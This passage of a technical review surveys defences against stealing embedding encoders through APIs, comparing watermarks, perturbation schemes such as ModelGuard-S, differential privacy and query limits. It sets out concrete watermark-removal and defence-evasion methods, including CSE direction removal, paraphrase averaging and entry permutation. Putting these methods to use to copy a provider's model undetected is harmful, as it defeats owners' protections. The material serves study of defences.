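A watermark is meant to make a surrogate detectable, not to make it worse. The provider makes a small, secret change to some vectors, hoping the surrogate will learn it, and can later query a suspicious service to look for the mark.

Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, introduced the first such scheme for text encoders, EmbMarker. The provider secretly picks 20 moderately common trigger words and one target vector $e_t$. If a text contains $q$ different trigger words, its clean vector $c$ becomes

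$$v = \frac{(1-Q)\,c + Q\,e_t}{\lVert (1-Q)\,c + Q\,e_t\rVert}, \qquad Q = \frac{\min(q, 4)}{4}$$

Most texts contain no trigger words, so their vectors don't change. One trigger word mixes in a quarter of the target vector, and four replace the clean vector completely.

To check a suspect, the provider sends it some texts made only of trigger words and others without any. If the first group's vectors are closer to $e_t$ by a statistically significant margin, the suspect is probably a copy. In tests with an OpenAI encoder, Peng and colleagues detected the watermark in surrogates on all four text collections. The watermark changed customers' accuracy by about 0.2 points at most.

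### Removing the mark

Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *WARDEN*, showed how a thief can remove EmbMarker's watermark without knowing the trigger words or the target vector. Their attack is called CSE, for clustering, selection and elimination:

1. The thief groups the returned vectors into clusters.
2. Within each cluster, the thief compares the similarity of every pair of texts with their similarity under a public encoder. Pairs whose ranking differs most are suspicious, because a shared mark makes unrelated texts look alike.
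3. The thief finds the main directions that the suspicious vectors have in common and removes them from all the returned vectors.

For a direction $u$ of length 1, the removal step is

$$v' = \frac{v - (v\cdot u)\,u}{\lVert v - (v\cdot u)\,u\rVert}$$

The removed directions could be combined to reproduce the secret target vector with a cosine similarity above 0.99. In the results below, the strength of the mark is how much closer trigger texts were to the target than other texts, in hundredths of cosine similarity:

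| Text collection | Accuracy before and after CSE | Mark before and after CSE |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 93.12% → 90.46% | 3.56 → 0.99 |
| MIND (news) | 77.19% → 75.51% | 4.69 → 0.55 |
| AG News | 93.52% → 92.87% | 12.76 → 0.27 |
| Enron (spam) | 94.61% → 95.56% | 5.93 → 0.59 |

In CSE, as in perturbation recovery, the thief estimates what the provider added and removes it before training. CSE also uses a public encoder much as BESA uses shadow encoders. But CSE compares pairs of texts, which BESA's recovery network can't do.

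Unlike watermark removal, however, recovery is meant to make the surrogate more accurate. A watermark leaves little accuracy to restore, so the thief removes it only to avoid getting caught, and may accept a slightly worse surrogate in return. CSE deletes whole directions, including any useful information along them. On film reviews without a watermark, it lowered accuracy from about 93% to 87%, so a thief who wrongly suspects a watermark also ends up with a less accurate surrogate.

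Shetty, Teng and colleagues propose WARDEN in reply, a defence that uses several target vectors, each with its own trigger words. An attacker using CSE then has to find more directions, and the provider needs only one mark to survive. But each extra mark makes it more likely that an encoder that wasn't copied will match one by accident, and Shetty and colleagues warn of such false positives when the number of marks is large.

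In another attack, described in *WET*, Shetty and colleagues had a language model rephrase each text several times, then averaged the vectors of the versions, much like averaging repeated answers to reduce noise. Rephrasing drops some trigger words, so the average contains less of the watermark. On the Enron emails, the provider's ability to separate marked from unmarked texts fell from 97.4% to 68.9%, where guessing would give 50%, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The attack failed on AG News, possibly because the rephrasing model has more chances to introduce new trigger words in its longer texts.

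WET's watermark is a secret matrix that transforms every vector. It withstands this attack because averaging transformed vectors gives the same result as transforming their average. To check a suspect's vectors, the provider applies the inverse matrix and compares the results with its own vectors. *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) argues that changing every vector may make them less useful, although the loss of accuracy in the tests above was small.

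WET has a simpler weakness. A thief can reorder the entries of the stolen vectors, which doesn't change any distances between them but makes the inverse matrix useless. Shortening the vectors also works. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) describes using principal component analysis to reduce them to 1,024 entries.

Chen and colleagues compared four schemes under the same attacks. One was EspeW, which marks only selected entries, and another was their own, GeoMark:

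| Scheme | CSE | Rephrasing | Shifting entries | Keeping 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | Fails on MIND | Fails on SST2 | Survives | Survives |
| EspeW | Survives | Fails on SST2 | Survives | Survives |
| WET | Survives | Survives | Fails on all four | Check impossible |
| GeoMark | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

GeoMark replaces trigger words with regions of the feature space. It picks five widely separated vectors and marks any vector that falls near one of them, so a rephrased text usually still gets the mark. It moves all marked vectors towards the vector of one real text, and the provider can request that text's vector from the suspect too. Reordering the entries of the suspect's vectors therefore changes both sides of the comparison equally. But these attacks all predate GeoMark, and a thief who knows how it works might find a better one.

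The experiment closest to BESA tested a watermark with a different purpose, proving where a stored vector came from. *HaloMark* (Sharma, 2026) trained denoising networks to remove the mark using pairs of clean and marked vectors, just as BESA trains on clean and perturbed ones. The networks' outputs had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the clean vectors. Against an adaptation of EspeW, a network trained on 100,000 pairs lowered the detection score from about 0.71 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Sharma's own scheme kept a score of at least 0.997.

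Whether any watermark survived depended on the encoder. Sharma measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which an encoder's vectors vary. On encoders whose effective rank was below about 19% of the number of entries in the vector, ten training pairs were enough to defeat every watermark tested. This agrees with the earlier projection example, where effective rank was about 6% of the number of entries.

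However, Sharma's attacker has a large advantage over an API thief because it has real clean vectors from the protected encoder, paired with versions marked under the same secret key. BESA would have to use invented keys and vectors from shadow encoders instead.

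## Which perturbations resist recovery?

A perturbation resists recovery only if it maps many different clean vectors to the same output. If each clean vector produced a different output, an attacker who could reproduce the perturbation could in principle reverse it, however distorted the outputs looked. The clean vectors that share an output must also differ enough that confusing them hinders the attacker. Rounding to two decimals merges many vectors, but they are so similar that the attacker loses almost nothing.

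Tang and colleagues built ModelGuard-S, a defence for classifiers, on this principle. Their lower bound on recovery error rises with the attacker's remaining uncertainty, so they looked for answers that leave as much uncertainty as possible while staying within a set distance of the true ones. This is a rate-distortion problem, and a classical solution is vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with an entry from a limited list.

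### How ModelGuard-S answers a query

The provider keeps a list of stored answers, called centroids, for each class. Every list starts empty. The provider also sets a distortion limit $\epsilon$, which caps the sum of the absolute changes to the class probabilities. For each query:

1. The classifier computes the clean probabilities, and the provider opens the list for the most likely class.
2. If no centroid on that list lies within $\epsilon$ of the clean answer, the provider adds the clean answer to the end of the list.
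3. The provider returns the first centroid on the list that lies within $\epsilon$.

The top label never changes, because every centroid on a list has the same most likely class. Here is an invented example with three classes and a limit of 0.5:

| Query | Clean answer | Distance to centroid 1 | Distance to centroid 2 | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | – | – | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the new centroid 1 |
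| B | (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.4 | – | Centroid 1 |
| C | (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | 0.6 | – | (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), the new centroid 2 |
| B again | (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | Centroid 1 |

The second time, B is closer to centroid 2 but still gets centroid 1. New centroids only go at the end of the list, so the first suitable one always stays first.

An attacker who receives centroid 1 can't tell which clean answer in that group the classifier computed. The best guess is the group's average.

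However, queries A and C got their exact clean answers, as does every query that creates a centroid. This hardly matters if there are few centroids. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, with a limit of 1.5, 50,000 queries created at most hundreds of centroids, and the lists grew slowly after the first 4,000 queries.

### How well it works on classifiers

Tang and colleagues compared the defences at a distortion limit of 1.0, where the largest possible distortion is 2. The limit didn't apply to Adaptive Misinformation, rounding or returning only the top label, whose distortion they couldn't adjust. The table gives the copy's accuracy, first for an attacker who trains on the returned answers and then for the best of all the attacks they tried:

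| Defence | Caltech256, no recovery | Caltech256, best attack | CUB200, best attack | CIFAR-10, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 83.00% | 71.28% | 87.86% |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 76.92% | 82.81% | 71.35% | 86.58% |
| MAD | 66.20% | 82.80% | 71.16% | 87.20% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.22% | 82.78% | 71.61% | 87.13% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.53% | 81.76% | 66.33% | 87.37% |
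| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 80.83% | 67.69% | 85.63% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 75.17% | 55.56% | 85.36% |
| Top label only | 72.47% | 75.81% | 53.33% | 86.16% |

On Caltech256, the best attack gained 25 points against ModelGuard-W but only 3.5 against ModelGuard-S. However, ModelGuard-W protects the classifier much better against a thief who doesn't attempt recovery, so the provider has to decide which kind of thief to expect.

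Returning only the top label protects the classifier about as well as ModelGuard-S, and slightly better on CUB200. But ModelGuard-S is more useful to customers, who still get approximate confidence scores. Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could use those scores to spot images unlike the classifier's training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection with top labels alone always scored 0.5. With ModelGuard-S, it scored at least 0.8 for limits up to 0.75, and in most cases at least 0.7 for limits up to 1.5.

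No defence helped much on CIFAR-10. With only ten classes, the top label alone is nearly enough to copy the model, and a copy trained only on top labels reached 83.51%. An attacker can always discard the other numbers, so no defence that keeps the top label correct can prevent this attack.

The strongest attack in most of these tests, partial Bayes, only approximates the ideal one, so a better attack on ModelGuard-S may exist.

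### Why the same input should always get the same answer

If the provider returned the nearest centroid instead of the first suitable one, B in the example above would get centroid 1 the first time and centroid 2 the second. Their average, (0.75, 0.2, 0.05), is 0.1 away from the clean answer, while centroid 1 alone is 0.4 away.

This leak appears in Tang and colleagues' repeated-query experiment, where averaging cut the mean recovery error by about a third on the Caltech256 answers that changed. On CIFAR-10 the error fell further, from 0.463 to 0.252, but only 393 of 50,000 answers changed. In every test, fewer than 5% of the answers changed, too few to noticeably affect the copy's accuracy. The leak could be larger on a busy service where other customers' queries keep adding centroids.

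A provider that uses random noise can also return the same vector every time it receives the same image, by generating the noise from a secret key and the image. But the attacker can average the vectors returned for many copies of the image, each with one pixel changed slightly, because each change produces fresh noise and barely moves the clean vector. To prevent this, the provider would have to tie the perturbation to the region where the clean vector lies instead of to the exact image, as a stored centroid does.

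Returning centroids doesn't prevent recovery completely. In what Tang and colleagues call the smoothing attack, the attacker queries three randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image and averages the answers. If the versions fall into different groups, the average reveals more than any single answer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised the copied model's accuracy against ModelGuard-S from 57.52% to 59.74%, the best result of any attack. It raised accuracy from 55.54% to 61.19% when the defence returned only top labels, and made no difference without a defence.

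### Would it work on feature vectors?

Tang and colleagues write that their method could be adapted to other tasks, but they tested it only on image classifiers. Feature vectors are a much harder case. A classifier's provider can distort the probabilities considerably without changing the top label, so customers who need only the label lose nothing. A feature vector has no equivalent part to preserve, because one customer's task may depend on directions that another customer ignores, and the provider doesn't know which directions each customer needs.

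The number of centroids is a bigger problem. Class probabilities need few centroids, even with 256 classes. If two answers both give the same class a probability of at least 0.5, their total difference can't exceed 1.0, so with a limit of 1.0, one confident centroid can serve all the confident answers for its class. Feature vectors don't cluster this way, because contrastive training pushes the vectors of different images apart.

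A rough calculation shows how fast the list would have to grow. Suppose clean vectors vary equally in $D$ independent directions and follow a bell curve in each. Learning which of $N$ centroids came back can lower the attacker's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by at most $\ln N$. Putting this into Tang and colleagues' lower bound gives

$$\frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{variance of clean vectors}} \;\ge\; N^{-2/D}$$

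To keep the error down to 10% of the variance, the provider therefore needs at least $10^{D/2}$ centroids:

| Independent directions | Centroids needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 10,000 |
| 32 | $10^{16}$ |
| 48 | $10^{24}$ |
| 512 | $10^{256}$ |

The row for 48 is probably the most realistic. Wang, Cui and colleagues estimated that text vectors have an average local intrinsic dimension of about 48, meaning that realistic vectors vary in roughly 48 directions around a given one. The encoders they studied return 768 numbers per text. Commercial encoders can return more. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) lists 1,024 for one of Mistral's and 1,536 for one of OpenAI's.

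No provider can store $10^{24}$ vectors. With a shorter list, most queries would land far from every centroid, and ModelGuard-S would make each of them a new centroid and return its vector unchanged. For vectors of length 1 spread evenly over 48 dimensions, with a limit of 0.5 on straight-line distance, the chance that any particular centroid lies close enough to a new vector is about 1 in $10^{16}$, so the defence would almost never alter anything. Real vectors cluster more than this, so near-duplicates would sometimes share a centroid, but a thief can avoid this by choosing varied images.

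The provider could instead fix the list at, say, a million centroids and always return the nearest. The formula then gives an error of at least 56% of the variance, and neither a recovery network nor a customer can reduce it below that. A million groups might still be enough for some tasks, such as telling traffic signs apart, but a customer who needs finer distinctions would need another provider.

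Rounding each entry coarsely needs no list, but it resists recovery less well than sharing a centroid. If 512 entries vary in only 48 directions, their rounding errors are partly redundant, and an attacker who knows those directions can remove much of the error by projection. Sharing a centroid does not create this redundancy.

### Quantisation and differential privacy on text encoders

No published experiment appears to have tested vector quantisation or differential privacy against encoder theft. Recent tests of these defences concern inversion, a different attack in which someone obtains stored vectors and tries to reconstruct the original texts.

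Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, tested 8-bit quantisation, which allows 256 values per entry. On one collection, the score for reconstructed text fell from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100, while search quality stayed the same. On another, the reconstruction score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

8-bit quantisation removes very little information, although these results look good for the provider. If the largest entry in a vector is five times the typical size, the rounding error is only about 0.01% of the variance. The details are still there, and the attack probably failed because it was trained on unquantised vectors. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) supports this reading. It describes hiding secret data in feature vectors through small changes, and the data survived the 8-bit quantisation that vector databases commonly apply.

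Gaussian noise looked similarly effective until an attacker adapted to it. Wang, Cui and colleagues' noise-removing network, described earlier, brought the score for reconstructed text to 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for clean vectors. Seputis and colleagues did not test an attacker who trained on quantised vectors, so their figures provide little evidence about resistance to recovery.

Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. In the version used for feature vectors, a randomised API $M$ must satisfy

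$$\Pr[M(c)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\eta\, d(c,c')}\,\Pr[M(c')\in S]$$

for any two clean vectors $c$ and $c'$ at distance $d(c,c')$ and any set of answers $S$. The smaller the privacy parameter $\eta$, the harder it is to tell which of the two vectors produced an answer. *ALGEN* (2025), a paper on inversion, describes two mechanisms that meet this condition. One adds Laplace noise, whose probability falls off as $e^{-\eta\lVert z\rVert}$ with the length of the noise $z$.

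In many dimensions this guarantee requires a lot of noise. The average length of the noise is $D/\eta$, where $D$ is now the number of entries. For 768 entries and $\eta = 10$, that is 77 times the length of a clean vector of length 1. According to Wang, Cui and colleagues, customers barely notice noise with a length of about 0.28. To reduce the average to that length, the provider would need an $\eta$ of about 2,700. The guarantee would then give no protection, because the two probabilities could differ by a factor of $e^{2700}$ for vectors a distance of 1 apart.

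The guarantee also doesn't address encoder theft. It hides which input produced an answer, but an encoder thief chose the input and wants to learn the function. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) preserves accuracy by concentrating noise on the dimensions that reveal whatever the user wants to hide. It reports less leakage and better downstream results than two earlier methods on six datasets. An encoder thief wants all the dimensions, so that accuracy benefit wouldn't carry over. If the noise averages zero, training the surrogate also removes much of it.

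Ren and colleagues left differential privacy out of their tests because they found few public implementations. This is a weak reason, since adding Laplace noise takes a few lines of code. They did test Gaussian noise, which is a standard mechanism for differential privacy when the provider calibrates its strength, so those results are the nearest available evidence on whether differential privacy resists recovery.

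A provider could also stop returning full vectors. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* suggests returning only similarity scores. This would end many uses of an encoder API, such as training a classifier on the vectors. It would also slow model extraction rather than prevent it, because the similarities between all pairs in a set of inputs determine their vectors up to a rotation or reflection, and a surrogate trained on rotated or reflected vectors works just as well.

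### When is defence possible?

In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding ask when perturbation can make theft uneconomical. They compare the cost of copying a model through its API with the cost of collecting data and training one independently. They call a defence "potent" if the ratio of the copying cost to the independent training cost, including data collection, grows without limit as the thief demands a more accurate copy.

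Their results depend on what the provider knows about the thief. If the thief predicts each answer by averaging the answers to the most similar queries, no perturbation with an average squared size of $U$, which is also the customer's loss, can raise the thief's worst-case error beyond the order of $U$. A constant shift reaches this limit, but independent noise does not because the thief averages it out.

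The provider can do better against a thief who fits a polynomial, by using a defence called Order Disguise to trick the thief into choosing too high a degree. For $n$ queries drawn from a normal distribution, the ratio of the thief's error to the customer's loss grows at least as fast as $(\ln n)^2$. But the provider has to know the thief's method and see all the queries before answering any of them, whereas an API has to answer each query straight away.

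Wang, Yang and Ding also tested a hate-speech classifier. At an assumed price of one cent per query, an attacker could build a copy with 90% of its performance for $10, while labelling the original training data would have cost over $1,000. Independent perturbations barely hindered the attacker. The team's own defence, Misleading Shift, pushes every answer towards the most common class among the queries, and the resulting copy gave nearly every input the same label.

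Misleading Shift fails the test at the start of this section, however. For two classes, with $y$ the clean probability of the more common class and $\hat y$ the returned one, it amounts to

$$\ln\frac{\hat y}{1-\hat y} = \ln\frac{y}{1-y} + \delta$$

Different clean answers always produce different returned answers, so a thief who can estimate the single number $\delta$ can undo the defence completely. A small set of labelled sentences would probably be enough to estimate it, but the thief in the experiment didn't try. As with ModelGuard-W, a perturbation that ruins a naive thief's copy can be easy to reverse.

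The theory covers models that return a single number, and feature vectors have no most common class for an attacker to exploit. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, judge that existing theory can't yet quantify the basic limits of model theft, and this is certainly true for encoders.

### Query limits, anomaly detection and authentication

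Ren and colleagues suggest that providers limit how often each user can query, detect anomalous queries and strengthen authentication. They tested none of these.

They argue for query limits on the grounds that BESA needs many queries, but BESA adds none to the attack it supports. Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's encoder with 5,000 queries, which would have taken five days under a limit of 1,000 a day. Using the API for their four downstream tasks would have taken about 291,000 queries, so a limit strict enough to prevent the copying would also have prevented this legitimate use. Copying larger encoders may take more queries. Raelijohn and colleagues point out that the attacker in earlier work on copying commercial text encoders had unrestricted access, so those results don't show how well such theft works under a limit.

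Query limits are more useful when combined with independent noise. By Wang, Yang and Ding's formula, halving the thief's queries has the same effect as doubling the noise variance, and the limit doesn't affect customers who stay below it.

Anomaly detection works only if an attacker's queries look different from a customer's, as Tang and colleagues point out, and an attacker can send ordinary photographs. Ren and colleagues note that many detection systems send suspected attackers perturbed answers, which BESA can then try to repair. A provider can refuse to answer instead, which leaves BESA nothing to repair, but then every false alarm cuts off a customer.

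Stronger authentication makes it harder to open many accounts. This would help defences such as B4B, which treat each account separately and become much less effective when a thief spreads queries over two accounts. It would not hinder a thief who sends 5,000 ordinary photographs from one verified account.
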